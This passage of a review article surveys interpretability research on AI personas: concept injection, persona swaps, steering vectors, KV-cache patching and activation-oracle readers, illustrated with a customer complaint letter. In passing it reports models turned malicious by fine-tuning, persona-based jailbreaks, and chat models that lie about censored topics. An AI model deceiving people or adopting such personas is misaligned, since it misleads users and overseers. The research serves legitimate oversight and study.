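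Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models or better, so the labels could be predicted without the hidden states. The same could be true of a model's estimate of Hale.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem with concept injection, which adds something to the hidden states that is not in the text. In one example, Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. Lindsey then told Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added the difference to its activations and asked what it noticed. Claude reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which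 it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength.

Another of Lindsey's experiments addresses whether a model can consult its earlier states. Lindsey made Claude's response begin with an out-of-place word, "bread", and then asked Claude about it. Claude normally called the word an accident, but when Lindsey added a "bread" vector to the activations from before the response, Claude accepted the word as intentional. So a later answer can depend on earlier hidden states, at least under these artificial conditions. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, and that other details in the models' reports may be made up.

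Singh and colleagues question what models detect in such experiments. They added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but nobody altered its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injections in these trials too, and could not reliably tell the two cases apart even when the prompt offered both as answers. This suggests that the models noticed only that something was unusual, though the researchers had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey used. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly argue that models can detect an anomaly but may be unable to identify the concept. Such detection would be of little use for learning about an inferred author, which requires identifying the content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under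 favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Why it is still worth asking

Asking a model who wrote a text takes little effort and can be very accurate, and some models' stated confidence is a useful guide to when their answers can be trusted. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 named the right author 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. DeepSeek had the highest average stated confidence of the models tested but was usually wrong, so researchers have to check for each model whether confidence is a reliable guide to accuracy.

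Direct answers are also a baseline for every method that reads hidden states. If a reader model describes Hale as an angry engineer, the company should check whether its own model gives the same description when asked, and whether a second model gives it from the letter alone. If both do, the description may be correct, but reading the hidden states has added nothing to what the letter shows.

Direct questioning is a fair baseline only if the questions are well worded, because badly worded ones make any other method look good. The comparison on Qwen3-8B used 32 wordings for this reason, and descriptions of hidden states still revealed more about authors than direct questions did. For Hale, the company could put each question to a fresh copy of the conversation, vary the wording and the order of the options, and try it both with and without reasoning. For traits such as age, occupation and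 mood, direct questions may be enough for most purposes. They are less likely to reveal a suspicion the service agent has reason to withhold, such as that Hale invented the fourth breakdown.

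## Does moving a persona's activations into another context move the character?

If a company solicitor answered M. Hale instead of a polite service agent, the same letter would get a colder reply. A persona swap tests which hidden states make that difference. It doesn't put the character into words, as a readout does, but it can show that particular states influence what the model writes. For Hale's letter, the procedure would be:

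1. Write two prompts that differ only in the character, such as "You are a service agent" and "You are a solicitor", and put Hale's letter after each.
2. Run the model on the solicitor prompt and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
3. Run it on the service agent prompt and replace the state at the matching token and layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model write its reply, and compare this with its normal replies as each character.

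If the altered reply admits nothing and reserves the company's rights, the copied state contained enough information about the solicitor to change the output. If the reply stays polite, the state may not represent the solicitor, or the service agent's character may come from somewhere else.

A researcher can also swap what the model has inferred about its user. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) runs the model on one prompt with cues to the user's identity and on one neutral prompt, then copies the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. The last token comes after all the cues and gives the two runs a matching position even if the prompts differ in length.

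### One-word identities

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used prompts that differed by only one word. Each prompt told the model to answer as one of 16 kinds of student, such as a "good student", a "bad student" or an "Asian student". The model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 14,000 questions. Most experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, and two other models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters served as checks.

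The identity made little difference to the answers. Students with negative attributes did worse than those with positive ones, but the average difference in the probability of the correct answer was 0.27 percentage points. Racial identities showed no clear pattern.

To find where the identity had its effect, Poonia and Jain took ten pairs of identities and, for each pair, kept only the questions that the model got right as one student and wrong as the other. They then patched the outputs of individual components from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. The main components of each transformer layer are an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's state separately. The largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1–3 and the attention parts of layers 9–11.

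In the first MLP, patching only the identity word's position worked nearly as well as patching every position. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the output, so their influence must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use to shape the answer. In support of this, several attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) gave less weight to a racial identity word after they replaced the early MLP outputs with those for a word like "good".

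This account is plausible, but part of the evidence is unsurprising, because the two runs barely differ that early in the network except at the identity word, which leaves little else to patch. The experiment also covers only questions where the identity changed the result, and the model was probably close to undecided on those. It shows how a word can change an answer in a small model, but "good student" is much simpler than a character with views and a manner of speaking.

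### Do persona and task add up?

Fuller characters appear in Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, which studies prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". Xu compares four prompts. Each has either a persona X or the neutral "a thoughtful person", and either a task Y or a neutral request for advice about a difficult decision. With B for the neutral baseline, h_XB is the hidden state for the persona with the neutral task, and so on:

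- persona effect: Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB
- task effect: Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB
- combined effect: Δ_XY = h_XY − h_BB
- interaction: Δ_XY − Δ_X − Δ_Y

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and was (1, 1) at baseline, (3, 1) with the Buffett persona alone and (1, 4) with the book-recommendation task alone. The persona effect would be (2, 0) and the task effect (0, 3), so adding both to the baseline would predict (3, 4). If the real state was (3, 5), the interaction would be (0, 1), which is the part of the state that comes from combining the persona and the task.

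Xu replaced the real state h_XY with the sum h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next ten tokens changed, using KL divergence (0 means no change). For the small model Gemma-2-2B, with Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou as personas, the median divergence at the last prompt token rose from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. A larger test with eight longer personas and six tasks gave 0.229 at layer 14. Two small Qwen models showed a similar pattern. The sum is therefore a good substitute for the real state in early and middle layers, near the start of the answer.

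The low divergence doesn't by itself prove that the effects add, because the prompt still contains the persona's description. If the substituted state lacks something, later layers can read it again from the KV cache, and an early substitution leaves more layers that can do this. The directions of the effects are better evidence. At layer 14, with the longer personas, the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects had a median cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction, though the interaction was not negligible in size.

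### One state cannot replace the description

Xu next removed the persona's description from the prompt, so that the model read "As a thoughtful person" followed by the task. Inserting the saved sum at the last prompt token, at layer 14, should bring the persona back if that state carries it. Across 24 combinations of persona and task, the median divergence from the output with the full description was 3.05 with no insertion and 2.84 with the sum. Even the true state from the persona's own run lowered it only to 2.64. A perfect replacement would give 0, so the shares of the gap closed are:

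sum: (3.05 − 2.84) / 3.05 = 7%

true state: (3.05 − 2.64) / 3.05 = 13%

These are ratios of medians, so the share for any one persona could differ. Still, the true state has no approximation error but leaves most of the gap, so the main problem can't be that the two effects fail to add. Inserting the sum at more layers of the same token didn't help either. The divergence was 2.81 with three layers and 3.01 with nine.

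Removing the persona at one position also failed. Xu left the description in the prompt, subtracted the persona effect at the last prompt token, and had the model write 80 tokens. An output counted as in character if it contained at least one term linked to the persona, such as "single point of failure" for a software engineer. After the subtraction, 15 of 24 outputs (62.5%) were still in character, compared with 16 of 24 (66.7%) normally. Without the description in the prompt, only 4.2% were.

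The subtraction probably had so little effect because it left the KV cache for the engineer's description unchanged, so every token of the answer could still attend to it.

This result also weakens Xu's claim that the sum preserves the character. Xu considers the claim confirmed because 58.3% of outputs contained a persona term when the sum was substituted at the same position. But subtracting the persona gave a slightly higher percentage, so this test cannot distinguish a state that contains the persona from one that lacks it.

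### Editing the cache of earlier replies

Beckmann and Butlin changed many more positions. They used a conversation from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) in which a user gradually leads the open model Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. Beckmann and Butlin call the resulting character Aura, a name they take from the philosopher David Chalmers. They left the text unchanged and edited the KV cache at the tokens of the model's earlier replies. Across layers 32–47, they shifted the stored activations by about 15% along a direction that separates the usual Assistant from other characters.

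They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a "language model" with the edited one. They also asked twelve questions about topics such as experience and morality, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (Aura). The average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 with the edited cache.

This fits Xu's results if a character is spread over many token positions and the model retrieves it from them when processing each new token. Xu altered the activations at only one token, whereas Beckmann and Butlin altered them at every token of the earlier replies, at 16 layers. Their result also shows that the words of a conversation don't fully determine the character, because the model stopped speaking as Aura even though Aura's claims were still in the transcript.

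The two tasks may also differ in difficulty. Beckmann and Butlin moved a model back towards its usual character, while Xu tried to install a particular engineer or chef in a prompt that described somebody else. Beckmann and Butlin describe their results as preliminary.

In their other small experiment, they held the model near the Assistant end of the same direction while it wrote its replies, but not while it read the user's messages. At the user's tokens, the model's position along the direction was almost the same as without the intervention. They suggest that the model uses this direction to represent the user while it reads, and recovers its own persona from the cache when it starts to write. If so, a reading along this direction in the middle of Hale's letter would describe Hale, not the service agent.

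However, they measured only one direction, which could also be responding to the topic of the messages. The same hidden states may represent the assistant's persona in some other way. Pan and colleagues assume they do when they train reader models to recognise a pirate persona from the hidden states of a user's question about dinner.

### Replacing the cache layer by layer

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B play Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and explain why a user's sourdough starter had died. As the model answered, they replaced its K/V cache with the cache from a run in which it answered the same question in the role of Priya, an anxious and apologetic trainee programmer. They then counted words and phrases typical of Priya, such as "um",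 "oh no" and "bootcamp".

Priya's cache includes both her description and the answer she has already written, so the model might pick up her habits from that answer without taking on her character. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both runs processed the same tokens after their different system prompts. The table gives the number of Priya's expressions per 100 words in each version. The last column shows whether the hidden state at layer 28 in the control was closer to the researchers' average for Priya (positive) or for the nurse (negative).

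| Layers replaced | Expressions, cache from Priya's own answer | Expressions, same tokens in both runs | Shift towards Priya, same tokens in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 10.7 | +3.6 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 9.2 | +2.4 |
| All | 24.8 | 3.3 | +2.8 |

Replacing the middle layers worked best. It produced many of Priya's expressions and kept the wording fairly varied, while replacing the late layers or all layers caused a lot of repetition, such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing all layers produced the most expressions with Priya's own cache but few in the control, so much of that effect may have come from her earlier words. Replacing only the middle layers kept about two thirds of its effect in the control.

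Hidden states alone can give a misleading picture of a swap's effect. In the original version of the experiment, replacing activations in the late layers moved the state at layer 28 as far towards Priya as replacing those in the middle layers did, but the text was much more repetitive.

Priya is also hard to test, because many of her expressions are hesitations and a model that is breaking down may produce hesitations too. Sun and colleagues used only one question and one pair of characters, chosen because they were unusually far apart. They therefore don't claim to have shown control over a persona's behaviour.

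They also tried adding a vector to the residual stream at a single late layer, either 24 or 28 of 32, for each new token. In most of these tests, the model's state moved back by almost exactly the same amount on the next step. This may be partly because a vector added at layer 28 can reach later tokens only through the cache of the few layers above it and through the words the model produces. The vector has to be added again at every token, unlike a change to the cache, which lasts.

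### Directions averaged over many runs

Averaging over many runs gives a persona direction that doesn't depend on the words of any one of them. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a widely used recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, follow. For a trait such as sycophancy, the researcher writes five system prompts that encourage it and five that suppress it. The model answers 20 questions under each, which gives 200 answers. The researcher averages the hidden states over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers, and subtracts:

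v = mean(h with encouraging prompts) − mean(h with suppressing prompts)

To transfer the trait to a new context, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the hidden states while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Chen and colleagues extracted seven such directions from two open models: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. (Another way to get a vector for steering is to edit a natural language autoencoder's description of a state and rebuild the state from the edited text.)

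Stronger steering makes the text less coherent. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner when they pushed a model towards an extreme trait than when they pushed it away from one. Scores on MMLU hardly changed, so a test of knowledge would not have revealed the problem. They then traced the personas largely to three attention heads in a single layer (layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B). Steering only those heads produced the traits with much less damage to the text. Layer 14 is among the layers that worked best for Priya. Poonia and Jain also found that middle attention layers mattered, though in smaller models and for much simpler identities.

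These directions start from a trait somebody has chosen. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead searched for whatever fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on wrong advice in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, and the copies began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare hidden states before and after fine-tuning, picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each.

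The feature with the strongest effect, named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misbehaviour.

The same feature can reveal a character before it shows in the model's output. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, although the copy still scored 0% on the misalignment test. That is close to an unvoiced perspective, and it is a practical warning sign because copies trained on larger shares of bad data did misbehave. Detection was easier in this case because Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

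### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied how the characters a model can play relate to one another. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. For each role they used five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They discarded answers that a judge model rated out of character and averaged the hidden states from a middle layer over the rest, which gave at least one vector for most roles.

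They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most. A model's hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but a few directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles: 4 in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important one was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, close to the model's normal behaviour, and characters such as bards and ghosts were at the other. Lu and colleagues defined a similar direction, the Assistant Axis, by simple subtraction:

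axis = mean(h as the default Assistant) − mean(role vectors)

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. The axis is an average over hundreds of roles and presumably contains nothing about São Paulo, so the model must have made up the biography. Steering seems to select a kind of character, and the model fills in the details from the prompt and what it learned in training.

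Lu and colleagues also moved the axis from post-trained models into their base models. The base models then completed sentences such as "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professionals, including therapists and consultants, more often and with religious callings less often. So the Assistant seems to draw on human characters that the models learned before post-training.

To stop a model from drifting away from the Assistant, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for its position along the axis. With v for the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ for the minimum, the rule is:

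h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position along the axis. If the minimum is 5, the rule adds 3v to a state at position 2 and leaves any state at 5 or above unchanged. The rule reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of the models' other abilities. Lu and colleagues found it useful only when they applied it to several layers at once, and the best settings used 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

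### Swaps between a model and its fine-tuned copy

To locate a character that fine-tuning added, a researcher can give the original model and the fine-tuned copy the same prompt and swap their hidden states.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three small models for twelve behaviours. In one direction of the swap, the fine-tuned copy processed the prompt and the original model wrote the answer using the copy's cache. Habits such as answering in German usually transferred well, and harmful dispositions also transferred substantially. For example, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original never did on its own. When the original used the copy's cache for both the prompt and the answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time.

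The reverse swap, which gave the fine-tuned copy the original's cache, mostly removed the habits and dispositions. Learned skills, such as extracting records from text, did not transfer through the cache, so they seem to depend on the model using its changed weights as it writes. Loos and Eberle suggest that behaviours transfer if the original could already produce them, and that fine-tuning works like a steering vector written into the prompt's cache. Copies trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning seemed to depend less on the cache.

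They also found that the tokens that mattered most were in the system prompt and the chat template (the fixed markers around each turn), which were the same in every training example. The last token of the prompt had a particularly large effect on harmful dispositions. A character can therefore be spread over many positions and still depend heavily on a few of them.

Which tokens matter may depend on how general the character is. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained each model to show a behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, under one fixed system prompt, then tested whether it appeared under other prompts. They also replaced the trained model's states with the untrained model's at one layer. When the behaviour appeared only under its training prompt, replacing the states at that prompt removed more of it than replacing those at the markers that open the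 assistant's turn. The reverse was true when the behaviour appeared under many prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the markers carry a default persona shared by all contexts. A change to the service agent's general character might therefore show up at the markers, while a role described in the company's system prompt would depend more on that prompt's tokens.

Swapping hidden states between two versions of a model can also show why they give different answers about an author. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes on the hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often leaned toward the wrong answer. Post-training made the answers slightly worse on average. In two models, Laubrock swapped states between training stages.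 From the middle layers on, swapping states at the tokens of the text did not transfer the change in answers, but swapping them at the later tokens, which included the question, did. So two versions of the company's model could represent Hale in much the same way but describe Hale differently when asked.

An averaged direction can move between models too. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned models on unsafe medical advice, then subtracted the average state for safe answers from the average for unsafe ones. When they added the difference to the original Qwen2.5-14B's activations, the model gave unsafe advice on medicine and other subjects. The effect was strongest at middle layers and much weaker at early and late ones.

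### What an averaged direction loses

Suppose the heating company builds a direction for angry customers from 100 angry letters and 100 calm ones. The state for each angry letter is the sum of something that all angry letters share, c, and something particular to that letter, p. The average over n letters is then:

average = c + (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If the particular parts have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the second term is about 1/√n as long as a typical particular part, or about a tenth as long with 100 letters. This helps remove boilers and dates from the direction, but it also removes most of what distinguishes Hale from other angry people. Hale expresses anger by correcting temperatures and setting a fourteen-day deadline. A direction dominated by customers who write in capitals could make an imitation of Hale write in capitals too.

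Adding a second direction for formality would help only if anger and formality combine by simple addition. A sum of separate directions leaves out anything specific to being angry in a formal way, which Xu calls the interaction.

A single direction also reduces a character to one number. Lu and colleagues' axis placed an angel and a demon about equally far from the Assistant, even though the demon gave more harmful answers. Using more directions recovers some of the lost information, but the main directions that distinguish the 275 roles account for only 19–34% of the variation in hidden states across ordinary replies. Lu and colleagues think the rest is probably the content and syntax of the replies, but that content would include a character's particular beliefs.

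Wang and colleagues found the same limit in misaligned models. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any of their fine-tuned models. The "toxic persona" feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors. Other features, including one for sarcasm, produced those errors.

The meaning of a direction can change with the character. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study of a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the ordinary Assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. In an evil persona, it is strongly active for the phishing email. A researcher who moved only this direction into another context would transfer how strongly the character prefers something, without the values that determine what it prefers.

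Copying the cache from one run keeps much more of the character, but it also brings along that run's words and topic, as happened with Priya. For Hale's letter, a direction averaged over many solicitors might make the service agent's reply colder and more guarded, but it would contain no view about whether the fourth breakdown happened. To transfer the solicitor's suspicion about that breakdown, the company would need states that the model computed while reading Hale's letter as the solicitor.

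## Do readouts describe the target model or the reader's own guesses?

Suppose a reader model receives a hidden state from the end of M. Hale's letter and writes, "The author is an older engineer who has run out of patience." That may well be true of Hale, but it shows how the heating company's model represented Hale only if the reader got the description from the hidden state rather than guessing.

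### Three ways to arrive at the same sentence

The reader may have used privileged information. In that case, the target model combined the gauge log, the temperature corrections and the deadline into an estimate of the author. Its hidden state contains that estimate, and the reader has put it into words.

Text inversion could produce the same sentence. The target model's hidden state may encode no view of Hale, but it still preserves much of the letter's wording. The reader recovers phrases such as "corrections for temperature" and itself infers that an engineer probably wrote them.

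The reader may also have relied on its own knowledge. It may have decoded little from the hidden state beyond a complaint about a boiler. If it learned in training that people who write formal complaints about boilers tend to be older, technically minded and cross, it could have added those traits from that association.

These explanations lead to different predictions when the target model has an unusual view. Suppose the model took the old-fashioned phrasing for a young clerk's imitation of an employer. A reader with privileged information should then describe a young clerk. A reader that reconstructs the letter or relies on stereotypes would still describe an older engineer, which could be correct about Hale without reflecting the model's view.

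### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues first checked whether the usual tests of readers require hidden states. They gave an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B the original text and question from six factual tasks used in earlier research, such as naming a country's currency. This text-only baseline averaged 64% accuracy. A reader trained by Pan and colleagues' method, with hidden states from every token, also averaged 64%. Patching averaged 38%, even though it counted as correct if any of its 32 attempts contained the answer. With Ministral-8B, the text-only baseline averaged 68%, the trained reader 61% and patching 27%.

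Results on individual tasks differed from the averages. The trained Llama reader did significantly better than the baseline on athletes' sports and positions, and significantly worse on dishes' countries of origin. The scoring may also have lowered the baseline's results, because an answer had to appear within 20 tokens and an ordinary chat model tends to be wordier than a reader trained on short answers.

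The readers may still have used the hidden states despite this result. Both models have learned that Japan uses the yen, so a reader that recovers only the word "Japan" will get the answer right. So we can't tell from a high score on such a task whether the reader recovered anything more.

Li and colleagues then tested whether hidden states preserve enough of the text for text inversion to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states, and gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama that received no hidden states. With states from all the tokens, Llama averaged 64% on the six tasks, the same as the trained reader. With only one token's state, the reconstructions were much rougher, but the better of two reconstruction models still led to an average of about 31%, not far below patching's 38%. Text inversion is therefore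 possible in practice, at least for short inputs like these.

The strength of a text-only baseline depends on which model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, inferred much more about authors from their documents than Qwen3-8B did. A weak baseline can make hidden states look more informative than they are. The fairest baseline for a trained reader is probably a copy that gets the same training but receives the text instead of the hidden states. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their work on activation oracles and found that the two performed similarly, though they are too unsure of the experiment to treat it as strong evidence.

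### Facts that only the target model has learned

A better test uses facts that aren't in the text and that the reader has had no chance to learn. Li and colleagues built such a test, called PersonaQA. They invented people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and fine-tuned the target model, but not the reader, on biographies and interviews about them. The text that produces the hidden states gives a person's name but none of these attributes, so a reader can't find the favourite food by text inversion.

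There are three versions. In the original, people's attributes fit their names, so a name like Maria Silva would go with a plausible country. In the shuffled version, the attributes are unrelated to the names. In the third, the names and attributes are all invented, including the countries and foods. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the Llama models. Both methods scored zero on every attribute in the fully invented version.

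| Attribute | Text only, attributes fit names | Trained reader, attributes fit names | Text only, shuffled | Trained reader, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 36 | 72 | 2 | 3 |
| Food | 13 | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Drink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Music genre | 9 | 33 | 2 | 6 |
| Sport | 22 | 29 | 3 | 8 |
| Board game | 11 | 42 | 0 | 1 |

The reader was mostly describing what a name suggests, rather than using privileged information from the target model. Its accuracy on countries fell from 72% to 3% when the facts were shuffled. The target model had learned the shuffled facts too, so a reader that decoded them should have kept most of its accuracy. Li and colleagues also found that the readouts for the shuffled model matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones.

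The same failure would be hard to notice with Hale. If the target model had learned from earlier correspondence that this M. Hale was a retired dancer, a reader without that information would probably still describe an engineer.

The reader may be only partly responsible for these failures. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target could answer questions about the invented people, but a model may look up a person's favourite food only when a question requires it. The hidden state at the person's name might then contain little about food for any method to find. The zeros in the fully invented version may also reflect the reader's difficulty in writing a country name it has never seen.

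Li and colleagues also reversed the test, training the reader on a larger set of 200 invented people and taking hidden states from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. A reader that reports only what the target represents should fail completely. Instead, averaged over the six attributes, the trained reader was right 27% of the time and patching 37%. When the target had learned the facts too, the averages were 24% and 35%, so neither method did better. The reader may have identified the name from the hidden state, which is text inversion, and supplied the facts from its own weights.

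However, each attribute in this larger set had at most ten possible answers. A random guess among ten is right 10% of the time, so under the any-layer rule, 32 independent guesses would include the right answer 1 − 0.9³² = 97% of the time. We can therefore learn very little from the patching figures. The trained reader gave one answer per question, so its results are more useful. Its 12% on countries is close to chance, but its 45% on food is hard to explain by luck unless a few foods were very common. This is decent evidence that a reader can report facts the target never learned, but it doesn't show how often a reader does so when the target has a view of its own.

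Karvonen and colleagues answered with activation oracles, which they trained much more broadly than earlier readers. They built their own version of the shuffled test, with 100 people and 500 biographies and interviews for each. The target model processed only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle, trained on states from the original model, had to name an attribute. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with the full training mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%, with no clear difference between training mixtures. When the oracles only had to choose between two answers, they clearly outperformed both patching and readers trained on persona questions alone.

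The names don't help the reader guess the answers in this version, so the improvement is some evidence of privileged information. But part of the rise from 5% to 14% could come from learning to give short answers of the right kind, since a reader that names common sports and foods will sometimes be right. A better control would be to give the same trained oracle the hidden states for a different person.

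However, the 14% result may be closer to the maximum than it looks. Many attribute values had only three to five examples, too few to train a probe to find out what the states contained. A probe on Li and colleagues' larger set was right only 25% of the time. The fine-tuned models' own knowledge was also fragile. They answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly but were near chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. The test can't distinguish a poor reader from a hidden state that contains little information.

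### Same words, different states

A researcher can also keep the words next to the hidden state the same and change what came before them. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) did this with the oracle released for Qwen3-32B. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a necessary fact. In one pair, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. They took 54 neutral stretches of text, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning and compared the oracle's answers about the same words when they followed the complete version and when they followed the incomplete one.

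The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was. These results look bad for the oracle, but if Qwen did not detect the gap, its hidden states may have contained no information about it.

The oracle also did badly on other tests. In one, it had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before Qwen wrote them. It repeatedly predicted "10" and "12", including when the answer was 138 or −8,369. A grader judged 49% of its answers about a varied set of reasoning problems to be vague or generic.

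Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, falling to about 5% after they removed cases that a model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would change course at the same words but for a different reason. In one case, Qwen was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed correctly, but it repeated "units digit", which appeared just before the words the oracle was reading. Every other correct change in this experiment also repeated a nearby keyword.

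The reader's own knowledge made the results of a case study on censorship hard to interpret. Qwen's chat models know about topics such as the persecution of Falun Gong but often refuse to discuss them or lie about them. The oracle described the suppressed facts, but it did so more readily when it received no hidden states. The oracle is a copy of Qwen, and training it to answer questions seems to have weakened its censorship. A normal Qwen that read only the transcript did about as well as the oracle.

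The oracle had some successes. When Jakkli and colleagues steered Qwen very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the output remained almost identical to normal text. The oracle detected a change, but a model reading the output did not. The oracle also chose the right reason for a change of course from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the few words involved. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends two standard checks for future readers: tasks on which text inversion can't help, and a run with no hidden states.

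Bauer and colleagues replied that part of the problem was how researchers had scored the oracles. They recommend a ranking measure called AUC, which the original oracle's habit of answering "No" doesn't affect:

AUC = P(score for a random positive case > score for a random negative case)

On the sycophancy test, the oracle's accuracy was no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. To decide whether a particular customer is angry, the company would still need some letters with known answers to choose a cut-off.

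This can't fully explain the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy figure was already an AUC. The oracle scored 0.60 when it received the full response. A probe on the same states scored 0.77, which is probably too high because they tested it on its training data. Their test had only ten transcripts of each kind and used a larger Qwen model, so chance or the choice of model may account for some of the gap.

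The second part of the reply is that the oracle does better when it reads more tokens. On a test about changes of course, the original oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it read the state of one token and 2.10 when it read the states of the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's with the full text. Jakkli and colleagues had given the oracle only a few tokens. A reason for changing course may well be spread over a whole paragraph, as Hale's character is spread over the letter. Bauer and colleagues also found that hallucination fell roughly in proportion to the number of tokens they added. But more tokens make text inversion easier, which makes the comparison with a text-only reader more important.

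Tests that match only the nearby words have a weakness. The same signature has different hidden states under a furious letter and a cheerful one, partly because the model copies information forward from the earlier text. An oracle could tell the two apart by recovering a few angry phrases, even if the target model had formed no view of the writer.

Torrielli and colleagues avoided this by keeping the entire prompt the same and changing the model. Their verbalizers named each Taboo model's own secret word far more often than another model's, which rules out text inversion and the reader's own knowledge as explanations about as well as any experiment so far. With the User Gender models, the same question likewise led to different readouts depending on which gender the model had learned to assume.

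In both cases, fine-tuning had given the model one piece of information that was present in every conversation. A fleeting guess about Hale would leave a weaker signal in the hidden states. The company could adapt the design by fine-tuning two copies of its model, one to assume that customers who use technical vocabulary are professionals and the other to assume that they are hobbyists. If a reader trained on neither copy described Hale differently depending on which copy it was reading, the difference would have to come from the models.

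### Invented details

Even a reader that uses the hidden state may add things that aren't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this in their natural language autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran the autoencoder on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out every claim in the readouts that could be checked against the text and judge whether it was true.

Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records might correctly mention the Joseon dynasty but cite a chronicle that the passage never names. For Hale's letter, "formal complaint about household equipment" would therefore deserve more trust than "has written to the company three times".

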